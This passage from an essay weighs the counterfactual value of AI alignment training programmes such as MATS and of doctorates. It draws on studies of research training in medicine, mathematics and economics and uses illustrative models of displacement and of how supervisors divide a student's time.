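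Starting sooner could be worth a lot, though it wouldn't show up in a count of who eventually enters the field. If a junior researcher does half as much as a competent one, starting a year sooner adds 0.5 research-years, which is more than the whole training value of 0.35 in the first illustrative case. Starting four months sooner would add about 0.17. Ariel Gil, an alumnus quoted by AI Safety Camp, guessed that without the camp he would have started full-time work in the field at least a year later.

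Kidd's argument from applicants' choices is less convincing. People's choice of MATS shows that they expect it to be better than their next option, but not how much better. Someone with two good fellowship offers will pick one even if both would bring her into the field in the same month.

Kidd cited MATS's 2024 survey as evidence of acceleration. In it, 10% of alumni said the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said one to six months. These are again estimates by the people who benefited. The auditor replied that speed makes a comparison with rejected applicants easier, because evaluators can observe how long each person took to get a first job. A measure in months also provides more information than a yes-or-no measure, so the study could be somewhat smaller.

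Other commenters wanted stronger evidence than old records could provide. One who was familiar with evaluation in global health suggested that MATS admit one cohort partly by lottery and follow everybody for several years. Kidd objected that the field may have only a few years before AI matches human abilities in all areas, so every cohort matters. He said that choosing slightly worse fellows would waste the time of the best mentors, who volunteer and won't accept people they don't want. He added that MATS's most important results, such as new organisations, take 6 to 18 months to appear.

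These objections are serious for random assignment across the whole applicant pool, but much weaker for a lottery among applicants whom a mentor can barely tell apart. If ranking strong applicants is largely guesswork, as the analysis of MATS's data suggests, such a lottery would hardly lower the quality of the cohort. Another commenter thought it could even be fairer, if the programme announced it in advance and told the losers that they had been good enough. But a mentor may feel sure who ranks fourth and who ranks fifth even when the evidence doesn't justify it, and MATS can't do without her.

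The auditor pointed out that none of Kidd's objections applies to the study based on old records. Mentors would keep all their choices, and nobody would need to wait, because the earliest MATS cohorts finished years ago. The strongest worry about such a study is that a programme could run it privately and publish it only if the result was flattering. As a remedy, the auditor proposed that programmes publicly register their outcome measures and analysis beforehand, and that the people who code the careers not be told who had been admitted.

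Kidd also questioned who would do the work. He thought evaluating a safety programme requires a deep understanding of AI risk as well as statistics, and that Coefficient Giving employs most of the people who have it. His concern is fair if the aim is to judge whether an alumna's research will reduce the risk of catastrophe. But it takes much less expertise to find out whether she got a safety job sooner than someone who narrowly missed a place.

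### Who would otherwise have had the job

Even a perfect estimate of the training effect leaves out displaced candidates such as Tomas, who lost the audit post to Lena. The invented programme advertises an 80% success rate and produces six extra researchers. If equally good candidates would otherwise have taken four of those researchers' jobs, and they leave the field instead, the field gains only two researchers.

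Displacement also weakens the argument that programs are valuable because they help fellows start work sooner. A fellow who starts a year earlier adds a year's work only if the post would otherwise have been empty, or filled by someone weaker, that year.

None of the 17 programmes had published anything on this question. The closest attempt the auditor found was by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, which reported 15 cases where its headhunting led an employer to hire someone it wasn't otherwise considering. In those cases the employer wouldn't have hired the same person anyway, but that doesn't show how good the runner-up was.

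Employers are best placed to know what would have happened without a particular hire. The auditor suggested asking hiring managers, when they make an appointment, who else reached the final round and what they would have done if the chosen candidate had never applied. If asked later, they might remember the runner-up as worse than she seemed at the time. Records of how long vacancies stay open and how often employers readvertise them would also help show whether good candidates or jobs are scarcer.

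People with experience of the field currently give different answers. The grantmaker Julian Hazell wrote in 2025 that important institutions compete ruthlessly for a small pool of productive people, and that he often had fewer names to offer them than he would have liked, but also that many talented people were trying to enter the field without success. A later review of the field's talent needs found shortages mainly of senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers. If that is right, displacement is probably common in the junior research posts that most fellows apply for. It should be rarer among alumni who found organisations, because they create jobs that nobody else was about to fill, though they may still be competing for a grant that would have funded someone else's organisation.

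## What controlled studies in other sciences show about research training

Nobody has yet compared alignment fellows with the applicants who narrowly missed a place, but economists and sociologists have made similar comparisons in medicine, mathematics and economics. Their results give some idea of how much a researcher can gain from training.

### Doctors who wanted to avoid Vietnam

During the Vietnam War, young American doctors could do their military service as researchers at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency. Its Associate Training Program took new doctors for two or three years, placed them under experienced investigators and offered evening courses in basic science. Because of the draft, many doctors applied who would otherwise have had little interest in research. Anthony Fauci, who later directed the NIH's institute for infectious diseases,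 said he came because he had no choice. He thought he would probably have spent his life practising medicine in Manhattan without the programme.

The working paper *Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2020; revised journal version 2021) followed 3,075 men who reached the interview stage between 1965 and 1975. Of these, 1,929 took part and 1,146 didn't. The study became possible in 2015, when an archivist found index cards on the unsuccessful applicants that people had assumed were lost.

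The men who got in already had better records. To correct for this, the economists estimated each man's chance of admission from his publications, medical school, intended hospital and other facts. They gave more weight to men whose actual result was unlikely given their records. A rejected applicant with an 80% chance of admission counts five times (1 ÷ 0.2), because he stands in for the many similar men who got in. One with a 20% chance counts 1.25 times (1 ÷ 0.8). The economists also adjusted for who left research after training.

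| Outcome | Took part | Did not | Difference after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| First job focused on research | 69% | 46% | 17 points higher |
| Average papers over a career | 77.8 | 37.3 | 60–68% more |
| Joined the research elite | 7.7% | 2.2% | Odds 1.77 times as high |

The elite here means winners of the Nobel Prize and a few other high honours. Azoulay and colleagues write that participants were "twice as likely" to choose a research-focused position, but only the odds doubled. If 46% would have gone into research anyway, an increase of 17 percentage points brings the share to 63%, about 1.4 times as many people.

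The main weakness is that weighting corrects only for what the records contain. If the interviewers could recognise a future scientist from a conversation, some of the remaining difference is still due to selection. They don't seem to have been confident that they could. A member of the selection committee recalled that choosing was extremely difficult because few applicants had done any research. Harold Varmus, who had studied literature and later shared a Nobel Prize, suspected that he got his place because his interviewer's wife, a poet, complained that her husband's colleagues seldom talked about books.

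More recent evidence also suggests that future researchers are hard to spot. *Admissions to MD-PhD programs* (Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues, 2025) covers 4,659 graduates of programmes that combine a medical degree with a doctorate. Grades, test scores and the other available application measures didn't predict who went on to do research. But all these people had already been admitted, and the narrower range of grades and scores among them could hide some predictive power. Interviewers may also notice things that a transcript doesn't show.

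Two other results are hard to explain by selection alone. The effect on publications was at least as large among the 1,837 applicants who had published nothing, and whose promise was therefore hardest to see. Participants also went on to publish more basic science than rejected applicants, and more work connecting the laboratory to disease. The NIH taught this style of research, and interviewers could hardly have selected people for a talent for it, even if they could pick out clever people. The programme probably turned some doctors into researchers, even if the true effect is smaller than the estimate.

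The rejected men also got training, often at good hospitals, and participants spent only about six months longer in training overall. So the study measures the benefit of the NIH compared with the next best option. The effect on publications was smaller in the last years of the period. Azoulay and colleagues think this is most likely because good research training had become easier to find elsewhere. The effect of any one alignment fellowship should shrink in the same way as other fellowships open.

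### Postdoctoral awards and research grants

Most applicants for research grants already have a doctorate and a job, so studies of these grants show roughly what money does when little training comes with it. *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) examined all applications for the NIH's standard research grant, the R01, from 1980 to 2000. It found that a grant worth roughly $1.7 million led to only one additional paper over the next five years, an increase of about 7%. A likely explanation is that many rejected applicants found money elsewhere.

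*The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity* (2011), by the same two economists, studied applicants for NIH awards that pay recent doctoral graduates to do research under a senior scientist. It compared winners and losers over the same 20 years, including those on either side of the funding line. An award again led to about one extra paper in five years, an increase of about 20% for people at that stage, but a fellowship costs far less than $1.7 million.

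A later study of the same kind of award, *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career*, looked at the careers of people who applied between 1996 and 2008. The award raised the chance of getting any later NIH research award by 6.3 to 8.2 percentage points, and the chance of winning an R01, which usually marks the start of an independent career, by 4.6 to 6.1 points.

These effects are much smaller than those of the Vietnam-era programme because a rejected postdoctoral applicant often does a postdoc anyway, perhaps in the same laboratory on the supervisor's money. The studies then compare two people with nearly the same training, one of whom has an award on her CV, so they can't measure what a postdoc is worth compared with none. Another weakness of the career study is that its outcome is further funding from the agency that made the original award, and reviewers there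 may favour people it has already backed.

*The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* found that young medical researchers in Russia who won grants had no more papers, citations or doctoral theses than rejected applicants. Pooling the Russian data with similar studies from four other countries showed a small advantage for winners, but the paper attributes this to scientists who were already publishing a lot and would have published more anyway.

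### Losing a good teacher, or finding one

In *Quality Matters* (2010), the economist Fabian Waldinger studied teaching in a way that didn't depend on how students were selected. In 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and politically unwelcome professors, and German universities lost about 18% of their mathematicians. Göttingen, one of the best departments in the world, lost more than half of its mathematics professors, while some universities lost none. Students who had started their doctorates before 1933 couldn't have foreseen the dismissals. Waldinger used data on 690 people who finished doctorates in mathematics between 1923 and 1938. He compared how students fared before and after the dismissals in departments that lost eminent professors and in departments that didn't.

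He measured a department's quality by how often other mathematicians cited its professors' work. An increase of one standard deviation in quality raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points and the chance of becoming a full professor by 10 points. Because the government chose whom to dismiss for reasons unrelated to the students' talent, selection is a much smaller worry than in the NIH studies.

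It is less clear why losing their professors hurt the students. An eminent professor teaches, but he also suggests good problems, recommends his students' papers to editors and writes to colleagues who have jobs to fill. The students lost all of this at once, halfway through their degrees. Waldinger's result therefore shows that it matters a great deal whom a researcher learns from, but it doesn't separate the effect of the teaching from that of the connections.

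In *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (2020), Yifang Ma, Satyam Mukherjee and Brian Uzzi tried to separate what mentors teach from the benefit of their fame. Using records of nearly 40,000 scientists, they paired mentors who had similar publications and reputations, but only one of whom later won a prize. They compared the students trained before the prize, when its fame couldn't yet have helped them. The future winners' students were two to four times as likely as the matched students to win prizes, enter the US National Academy of Sciences or become stars in their field. The students who did best worked on their own topics and wrote few papers with their mentors.

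This is weaker evidence than Waldinger's, despite the larger sample. An ambitious student might sense which of two equally well-cited professors had the more exciting work, and the prize itself could help former students once it was awarded. The finding about independence has a similar problem, since the most able students may be the ones who can safely ignore their mentor's agenda. But the finding fits how the NIH programme worked. Christian Anfinsen, a Nobel laureate who taught there, thought it important that trainees chose their own problems instead of being "servants" in somebody else's research.

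The only randomised trial among these studies tested a much shorter programme, CeMENT, which the American Economic Association set up for women who are assistant professors. Small groups meet senior economists for two days to discuss their papers and how to get published, funded and promoted. The organisers chose participants by lottery, so those who missed out were, on average, just as able. In *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors?* (2010), Blau, Currie and colleagues reported that after five years the first group of participants averaged three more publications and 0.4 more major federal grants than the women who had lost the lottery, and were 25 percentage points more likely to have published in a top journal.

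Those effects are enormous for a two-day programme, but the five-year figures come from a single small cohort, so the true effects could well be smaller. The three-year results, which combined two cohorts, were positive but weaker. In a 2020 follow-up, Ginther and colleagues found that women who had taken part were more likely to have stayed in academic jobs and to have tenure at a leading department. The programme seems to work, but all its participants had already finished a doctorate and won a research post, and two days can't have taught them economics. They more likely learned to use their existing skills better and met people who would read their drafts.

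### Learning, status and money

Lena, who tested the lie detector in her fellowship, might have benefited in three ways. If the programme had collapsed the day after admitting her, but she could still say that she got in, any later success this brought her would come from *status*. If somebody had quietly paid her stipend and computing bills, but given her no mentor or title, any benefit would come from *funding*. If she had worked under the mentor but could never tell anyone, and was still better at checking results a year later, the improvement would come from *learning*.

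Learning, funding and status often lead to one another. A well-known fellowship can get Lena a job with excellent colleagues, who then teach her a lot. But the three are worth different amounts to the field. Learning improves her later research, and g in the illustrative formula measures that improvement. Funding pays for research now, so its benefit counts mostly toward the project's direct value. Status may only help Lena get a job that Tomas would have done equally well.

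Winning a grant can help a researcher's career even without any teaching. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared applicants to a large Dutch grant scheme for recent PhDs whose review scores fell just above or just below the funding line. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much research money as the near misses. The researchers found no evidence that this was because the first grant had enabled the winners to achieve more, and having won once seemed to be an advantage in itself.

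Part of the gap arose because the losers applied for further grants less often. This complicates the regression discontinuity study that the auditor of alignment programmes proposed. In the invented example, the share of applicants who entered the field jumped by ten points at the admission line, from 55% to 65%. But suppose that 60% of these borderline applicants would have entered the field without the programme. Then only five of the ten points are a benefit to those who got in. The other five come from people put off by rejection, which is a harm caused by the programme. Telling near misses that they had been good enough, as one commenter suggested for a lottery, might therefore reduce this harm as well as being fair.

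Rejected scientists can also go on to do better work than successful applicants. In *Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019), Yang Wang, Benjamin Jones and Dashun Wang followed 561 junior scientists who narrowly won an R01, a type of NIH grant, and 623 who narrowly missed one. More than a tenth of those who missed disappeared from the NIH system permanently. Among those who persisted, about 16% of papers from the first five years were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with about 13% of the winners' papers.

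The near misses may have done better because failure made some of them work harder, or pushed them towards better questions or collaborators, although the study can't establish which. Their average could also have risen because the weakest gave up. If the ten who would have written the poorest papers leave a group of a hundred, the average of the other ninety rises although nobody has improved. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing the worst performers from the winning group until both groups had shrunk by the same proportion. The near misses were still ahead, so dropouts alone don't seem to explain the difference.

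Neither result shows that training is useless, because an R01 is a grant for running research and the Dutch award also went to people who had finished their formal training. But the award winners in both studies would look impressive on their own, even though in one study the people who narrowly missed the award did better work. The grants and jobs that former fellows win therefore don't by themselves show that the fellows learned anything. The different style of research that the NIH's trainees took up is more convincing evidence, because having a fellowship on a CV doesn't teach someone how to connect a laboratory finding to a patient.

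### From three years to three months

These studies make it plausible that a good training programme lasting two or three years raises a trainee's chance of a research career by 5 to 17 percentage points, and they suggest that it raises the number of papers the trainee writes by 20% to about 70%. The lower figures come from comparing an award with its nearest substitute, and the upper figures come from the most intensive programme and the least certain correction for selection.

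As a first guess, the effect of a twelve-week fellowship might be proportional to its length. The table below applies this to a trainee who would otherwise produce one research-year a year. It assumes that a postdoctoral award lasts two years and that research output rises as much as the number of papers. The last column uses the illustrative formula's starting values for everything except g.

| Source of the estimate | Rise in papers | Share for 12 weeks | g | Net value |
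|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH postdoctoral award | 20% | 2.3% | 0.023 | −0.12 |
| Vietnam-era programme, two years | 49% | 5.7% | 0.057 | 0.00 |
| Vietnam-era programme, three years | 106% | 8.2% | 0.082 | +0.09 |

None of these values reaches the 0.10 assumed in the first illustrative case. The middle one is, by coincidence, almost exactly at the break-even point. A junior researcher who would otherwise achieve half a research-year per year would gain only half as much, and all three cases would lose value. Expecting a larger gain from twelve weeks requires believing that a fellowship teaches faster than the NIH did.

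Research training might teach more slowly at first. Azoulay and colleagues found that men who stayed in the programme for three years published 106% more than the rejected applicants, while those who stayed for two published 49% more. Taken at face value, the third year did more than the first two together. Those who left within a year did about as well as people who had never joined. That would make sense if trainees spend the first months learning the tools and only later practise choosing problems and dealing with the consequences. If so, twelve weeks would provide much less than a proportional share of the benefit of a longer stay. But only twelve men left within a year, and those who stayed for a third had probably already shown promise, so selection could explain some or all of the pattern.

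CeMENT suggests the opposite, since its participants gained a lot from two days. The best explanation is that they lacked a few specific things that a senior colleague could supply quickly. Some alignment fellows are in the same position. A physicist with a doctorate, or an experienced programmer who has never chosen a research question, may need only a good mentor's advice and an introduction to the right people. Someone who has just finished an undergraduate degree is more like the young doctors at the NIH, who had years of learning ahead of them. The same twelve weeks could therefore help one fellow a lot and another hardly at all.

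The effect on who enters the field is even harder to apply to alignment. The NIH programme reached doctors who would otherwise have gone into private practice, and the military draft gave them a strong reason to try research. Fewer alignment fellows need persuading, so a 17-point effect seems too high for most programmes, unless good applicants can't enter the field because nobody will supervise them.

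Papers and grants are also an imperfect guide to what an alignment funder wants. Winners of grants, professorships and prizes displace other candidates, so training can help individual careers more than it helps science. Alignment researchers can do valuable work that hardly anyone cites, such as a confidential audit that stops a company from releasing a dangerous model. The NIH trainees built up their advantage over careers of thirty years or more, whereas alignment fellows may have much less time.

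Azoulay and colleagues leave open how far the NIH programme could be diluted before its effect faded. MATS has some of the data needed to find out for alignment, because some of its fellows continue into the extension and the rest stop. It could compare fellows who narrowly won an extension with those who narrowly missed one. That would be fairer than comparing everyone who continued with everyone who stopped, since the fellows who qualify for an extension would probably have done better anyway.

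## Doctoral study as joint production of findings and researchers

The NIH trainees who seemed to gain most stayed for three years. The nearest equivalent for most alignment researchers is a doctorate, which should produce both findings and a researcher. Economists call this joint production. Sheep, for example, provide both wool and meat, but a farmer can choose a breed that gives more wool and less meat. A supervisor makes a similar choice between findings and training when arranging a student's week.

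### How a supervisor divides a student's time

Nadia, another hypothetical example, is a doctoral student in a group that tests ways of auditing language models. The group always needs models with deliberately planted bad behaviors to try its methods on. Her supervisor can ask her to spend the week making these models for colleagues' papers or planning her own experiment.

Let *y* be what the week adds to the group's findings now, and *ℓ* what it adds to Nadia's later work, both measured in weeks of a competent researcher's time. The week is worth *y* + *ℓ* to the field. To the supervisor it is worth

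*y* + *s* × *ℓ*

where *s* is the share of the later benefit that comes back to the supervisor, for instance because Nadia is still in the group. The values below are illustrative, with *s* at 0.2.

| How Nadia spends the week | *y* | *ℓ* | Worth to supervisor | Worth to field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making test models, in her first month | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 1.80 |
| Making test models, after a year of practice | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 1.10 |
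| Planning her own experiment | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.48 | 1.60 |

In the first month, making the models is the best use of Nadia's week for both the supervisor and the field, because she learns a lot and her colleagues get some use out of the models. A year later she has mastered the technique and makes good models quickly, so the supervisor has even more reason to keep her at it. But she has almost nothing left to learn from it, and the field loses half a week of research for each week she spends this way. With these numbers, the supervisor would prefer her to plan her own experiment only if more than about 62% of the later benefit came back to the group.

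Nadia may not complain, since her name goes on the papers. The supervisor needn't be acting cynically, because he or she may have promised results to a funder, and other students may be waiting for the models. Fellows rarely face this problem, since a twelve-week programme ends before a mentor can make much use of a technique the fellow has mastered.

Paula Stephan, an economist who studies science, compares laboratory heads to the presidents of small start-ups, who raise money and assemble a team to compete. In *How Economics Shapes Science* (2012), she argues that students and postdocs are attractive staff because they are cheap and temporary. This gives laboratories a reason to recruit more of them even when few research jobs await them. American biologists were worried about this long before her book appeared. In 1998 the US National Research Council recommended freezing graduate enrolment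 in the life sciences to avoid flooding a tight job market. Fitzpatrick, in *Private Funders Have a Role in the Training of Life Scientists*, welcomed the Council's report and complained only that it had taken so long. She noted that biomedical students had been spending six to eight years on their doctorates since at least the early 1980s.

Contrary to the model's assumption, letting a student plan her own work doesn't always reduce the group's output. A student who chose the question may work harder on it, and time spent teaching her can save time later. The Nature editorial *What makes PhD students happy?* (2025) argues that regular check-ins catch small problems before they become big ones, so good supervision also helps the supervisor's own research.

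### Who does what in Japanese laboratories

Shibayama, Baba and Walsh (2013), in *Adaptating Organization in Science*, surveyed 396 heads of Japanese biology laboratories. They divided research into six tasks, from choosing a subject to writing the paper, and asked whether the head, junior researchers and doctoral students had a leading role, a supporting role or no role in each. They then compared the answers with how often other scientists cited each laboratory's papers.

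Laboratory heads mostly did the planning and junior members mostly did the experiments, but junior members had a leading role in planning in about a third of laboratories. Each step up a three-point scale of junior members' involvement in planning was associated with roughly 30% more citations per staff member. One laboratory head explained that he respected his members' choice of topic, even when it seemed likely to fail, because biological experiments are so laborious that nobody gets through them without strong motivation.

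This is weaker evidence that training and output coincide than it seems, because the junior members included postdocs and other staff who already had doctorates. When Shibayama and colleagues separated the groups, laboratories in which only these more experienced people led the planning did well. Letting doctoral students lead too added nothing overall, and in basic research (work aimed at theory and general knowledge) it seemed to do some harm. One laboratory head described a doctoral student who was obsessed with an unpromising idea until somebody else's paper proved it wrong. The laboratory lost that student's output, though he may have learned something he wouldn't have believed from his supervisor.

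The conflict between producing good papers and training good researchers is clearer in writing. In basic research, papers drew more citations when the head did more of the writing and junior members did less, but students learn to write papers by writing them. More experienced heads handed over more of the writing, perhaps because a weaker paper would harm them less.

The survey can't establish what caused the differences in citations, since laboratory heads may give more responsibility to abler people. At lower-ranked universities, the benefit of involving junior members in planning was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The published version, *Organizational design of University laboratories* (2015), concludes that overlapping roles are more productive in basic research and a strict division of labour in applied research, and warns that the most productive arrangement may conflict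 with training. The researchers expect overlapping roles to help basic research because it is exploratory, but being basic and being exploratory were only weakly correlated in their data. Alignment research has a practical aim and few settled methods, so either conclusion could apply to it.

### Which students do well later

Shibayama (2019), in *Sustainable development of science and scientists*, measured the conflict more directly by following 791 doctoral students of 162 professors in the life sciences. Students with more autonomy performed worse in the short term and better in the long term. Supervisors bore the short-term loss but generally didn't share in the later gain, so they had an incentive to limit students' autonomy. In the model's terms, *s* was low. Some supervisors did recover the loss, through the student's labour or the reputation that successful former students brought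 them. But this typically happened when students had explored only a narrow range of topics, which made their work less original.

*Early career training and development of academic independence* (Yoshioka-Kobayashi and Shibayama, 2021) reports a survey of 188 Japanese life scientists, by then supervisors, about their own doctorates. As students, 46% had held major responsibility for choosing their subject and 71% for writing their papers. Those with major responsibility for choosing subjects, forming hypotheses and writing were an estimated 37% more likely to have become associate professors than those with none. Responsibility for planning and running experiments made no clear difference. People who had worked on unconventional topics as students were also more likely to publish original work later.

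These results held after controlling for what each person had published before the doctorate, which partly addresses the worry that supervisors trusted the best students with more autonomy. A bigger problem is that the sample includes only people who got academic posts and went on to supervise someone. It leaves out students who had complete freedom, wasted four years and left science, so the survey probably makes autonomy look safer than it is.

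Evidence from France is less favourable to independence. In *The impact of research independence on PhD students' careers*, Patsali, Pezzoni and Visentin studied 46,774 people who finished STEM doctorates between 1995 and 2013. They used software to measure how closely each thesis abstract resembled the supervisor's papers. An increase of one standard deviation in similarity went with a 2.1-point fall in the chance of an academic job within five years. But among those who started an academic career, those whose theses were closest to their supervisors' work gained more citations and larger networks of collaborators.

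Stephan and her colleague Sharon Levin have described the relationship as an implicit contract, in which the student contributes to the supervisor's work and later gets help in the job market. The French results only partly fit this description. Students who stayed close to their supervisors' research were less likely to get academic jobs, but those who got them seem to have benefited from joining an established line of work. Citations can also reflect working in a busy area as much as skill, so the result is weak evidence of which students had become the better researchers.

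### Problems chosen because they will probably work

A supervisor who gives a student a problem has good reason to pick one that will produce a thesis. In fieldwork at British universities, the sociologists Sara Delamont, Odette Parry and Paul Atkinson found that supervisors in the natural sciences identified the projects and assigned them to students. *Doctoring Uncertainty* (2001), by Delamont and Atkinson, describes new doctoral students' shock at discovering that real experiments often fail, unlike undergraduate ones, which teachers have arranged to work. The students had to learn the craft of getting a result, much of which nobody writes down.

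So these students learned a lot about one kind of failure, the experiment that doesn't work. Woo and Walsh (2025), who observed scientists at work, write in *The Cycle of Doubt* that preparing samples, carrying out syntheses and operating instruments can all fail in many ways, and anyone who spends four years in a laboratory will meet many of these failures. But a student whose supervisor has chosen a workable problem can assume that the experiment will eventually succeed if she gets it right. Over several years she learns persistence but, as with a replication, has little chance to discover that a question was a bad one or to decide to abandon it.

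In a survey by Shibayama and colleagues, some laboratory heads said they gave students safe projects so that the students could finish on time. In applied laboratories, these heads were less likely to involve junior members in planning. Heads who gave students scientifically important projects tended to involve them in planning and monitor them closely. A supervisor can therefore give a student a risky problem and still protect her by checking on her often enough that she loses weeks rather than years to a dead end.

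Groups can also pass on some knowledge of failure by talking about it. Wylie (2019), in *Socialization through stories of disaster in engineering laboratories*, describes how engineers use such stories to initiate the undergraduates who work with them. An alignment group could likewise tell its students about research questions that took a year and turned out not to matter. Hearing about a bad choice takes much less time than making one, but nobody has shown that it teaches as much.

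### The case for a doctorate in alignment

Adam Gleave, who did a doctorate at Berkeley and founded the alignment non-profit FAR.AI, makes the best-known argument for the doctorate in AI safety. In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, Gleave, Ortega and McGowan recommend it for future research leads, who generate research ideas, choose between them and decide how to respond to results, but not for most roles. Someone who wants to excel at running experiments will learn faster as an engineer on a great team, and people in communications, management or operations have little use for a doctorate.

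The argument depends on feedback because Gleave, like Nanda, thinks a good mentor's opinion can save months of waiting for a result. A student who proposes ideas every week therefore gets far more practice at judging them than someone working alone. A doctorate also provides several years of secure funding, which Gleave considers long enough to try two or more ambitious agendas. *How to PhD* describes it as a three-to-five-year runway during which it is hard to get fired and some advisers let students work on almost anything, though many students waste this freedom.

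Gleave advises students to improve their execution first, with frequent feedback from somebody who has time to give it. He thinks they can start with other people's ideas, and even with projects unrelated to safety, but should switch to their own ideas after the first year or two. This is a reasonable defence of an unimportant first project if the student later makes that switch, but Nadia's supervisor had no incentive to let her do so.

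Gleave thinks supervisors' incentives roughly match their students', because universities judge advisers partly by how well their students do. This is more optimistic than Shibayama's results suggest, though it may be truer in American computer science than in Japanese biology. But an academic career is only one thing a student might want, and Vitae's *The Supervisors Voice* (2026) reports that British supervisors no longer see a secure academic job as the most likely result of a doctorate. Vitae also found that university policies are often unclear about how far supervisors should help with other careers.

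Gleave concedes that a more serious weakness of a doctorate is that it teaches people to predict whether a project will work but hardly helps them judge whether the result would matter for safety. He suggests that students fill this gap with conferences, internships and discussion groups. The gap matters a great deal to an alignment funder, because a research lead who picks answerable but useless questions will waste other people's time as well as her own.

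#### Whether advisers teach bad habits

One reader objected that Gleave had missed the biggest problem, which is that many doctorates teach bad methods, reward obscure writing, encourage people to guard their ideas and sometimes give students an incentive to commit fraud. The reader argued that almost any other job would be better preparation if the only adviser available doesn't produce clear and honest research.

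Gleave agreed that such laboratories exist and that students should avoid them by reading an adviser's work closely and asking current students hard questions. But he disagreed that this made every other job better. He replied that even an ordinary doctorate drills people in simple precautions, such as comparing a method with a baseline, repeating a run with different random starting points and reporting the uncertainty of the result. He often found these missing from the work of safety researchers who had neither a doctorate nor close mentoring. Students also learn from classes, labmates, postdocs and peer reviewers. He had seen people with flawed advisers become fine researchers, though he acknowledged that admissions might explain much of their success.

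There is some evidence for both views. Yoshioka-Kobayashi and Shibayama found that supervisors tend to train students as their own supervisors trained them, even after changing laboratories and topics. They studied autonomy and choice of topic, not honesty, but if bad habits pass on in the same way, one poor adviser can affect several generations of students. Some support for Gleave's view comes from a survey of 5,052 Japanese doctoral graduates that recorded who had supervised them and how often, which Shibayama and Kobayashi (2017) used in *Impact of Ph.D. training*. *Impact of PhD Supervising Setting*, which uses the same survey, reports that frequent supervision by other academics at the university was associated with high performance later. Frequent supervision by the official supervisor was associated with finishing the degree and finding a related job. Students with help from several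 people may differ in other ways, but the pattern fits Gleave's claim that the adviser is only one teacher among many.

His examples of what a doctorate teaches are less persuasive reasons to spend years on one. A fellow can learn in a week to use baselines and repeated runs. Making this a habit takes longer, but a strict mentor or colleague could enforce it outside a university too.

### The case against

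A researcher who quit a doctorate in AI safety in Germany argues the opposite in *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*. The former student says that most academic papers have no effect on what anyone does. Researchers inside a company hear about urgent problems as they arise and can put their solutions into use, while academics may invent a problem, convince themselves that it matters and spend years on it. Academics also lack the computing power for much research on frontier models and can't examine the internals of the most advanced ones. The former student adds that doctoral students are often unhappy, which harms their work as well as their lives.

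This essay and Gleave's seem to disagree most directly about feedback. Gleave expects a doctoral student to get it every week, while the former student says that projects last for months or years and that people find out long afterwards whether the projects worked. Both can be right, since Gleave is describing a mentor's opinion and the former student is describing the outcome. They also agree that a great mentor matters more than the institution. The former student had in mind supervisors who meet a student once a week at most and may not know her topic, while Gleave had in mind supervisors at the best departments. Waldinger found that German mathematics students did worse after their departments lost eminent professors, which supports them both.

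They also agree on research taste. The former student lists it first among the good reasons to do a doctorate, since nobody develops it by following a manager's instructions. So they disagree less than the two titles suggest, and only about how many newcomers should aim to lead research and how many can find a supervisor good enough to teach them.

The former student also argues that taking a doctoral place can add a person to the field, whereas taking a job at a safety organisation usually doesn't. A safety organisation that turns down one applicant will usually hire another who cares about safety, as Lena's employer would have hired Tomas. A university department might have given the place to someone with no interest in safety. But the student adds a person only if the supervisor would otherwise have chosen someone for a different subject, and a professor who already runs a safety group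 would probably have picked another safety researcher.

Lack of computing power limits academics but isn't decisive, and the former student called it a "medium-sized deal". Academics can often show that an idea works on a model with about seven billion parameters, but then need someone with more resources to try it on a larger one. They can also afford to query frontier models or do small amounts of further training on them. The limit may have a greater effect on what they attempt, since the former student regularly dropped ideas that seemed to need too much computing power.

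### A doctorate, an engineering job or several fellowships

The table compares a doctorate with two other routes into research. Autonomy here means deciding how to do the work day to day, not choosing the problem.

| | Doctorate | Research engineering job | Several fellowships in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | High, sometimes more than the student can use | Moderate, because colleagues depend on the work | High, within a project lasting a few months |
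| Supervision | Often one meeting a week or less, plus labmates and postdocs | Frequent contact with a manager and team | At MATS, at least an hour a week with a mentor, who may change with each programme |
| Pay | Low but secure for three to five years | Usually much the highest | Reasonable while it lasts, with possible gaps |
| Access to frontier models | Mostly as an outside user | Best at the companies that build them | Mostly as an outside user, unless the mentor can arrange more |
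| Freedom to choose problems | Wide with some supervisors, almost none if a grant has fixed the topic | Narrow, since managers usually set the agenda | Limited by the mentor's interests and the deadline |

A person who completes four fellowships in two years may choose four problems and get opinions from four mentors. That is more practice at choosing problems than many doctoral students get, and having several mentors makes her somewhat less likely to copy one person's mistakes. But each project has to fit into a few months, so she may never pursue one question long enough to find out whether it was worth asking. She also has to compete with many other applicants for each place.

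Engineers get practice at execution fastest but get the least practice at choosing problems. Gleave thinks a year or two of engineering before a doctorate can be a good start, because the student then needs less help and can work independently sooner. He warns that the pay cut on starting the doctorate is hard to accept. The routes can also overlap. For example, a doctoral student might spend a summer on a fellowship and get some of the contact with safety researchers that her department lacks.

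### Who pays the student

A doctoral student's freedom to choose problems depends heavily on who funds her. The former student warns that a professor who has won a grant may hire someone to carry out that project, which removes the main attraction of a doctorate. An award directly to the student gives her more say. If she can take the money to another group, her supervisor also has a reason to care about what she is learning.

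In the United States, such awards became scarcer in 2025. The National Science Foundation offered 1,000 new graduate fellowships that April, about half as many as the year before, and added another 500 in June. Each pays the student $37,000 a year for three years. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, offers a small number of fellowships of $40,000 a year to students working on catastrophic risks from AI at American, British and Canadian universities. In Britain, the minimum stipend from the government's research councils was £20,780 for 2025–26. MATS pays a stipend of about $1,250 a week plus housing and meals, compared with roughly $710 a week for the American government fellowship.

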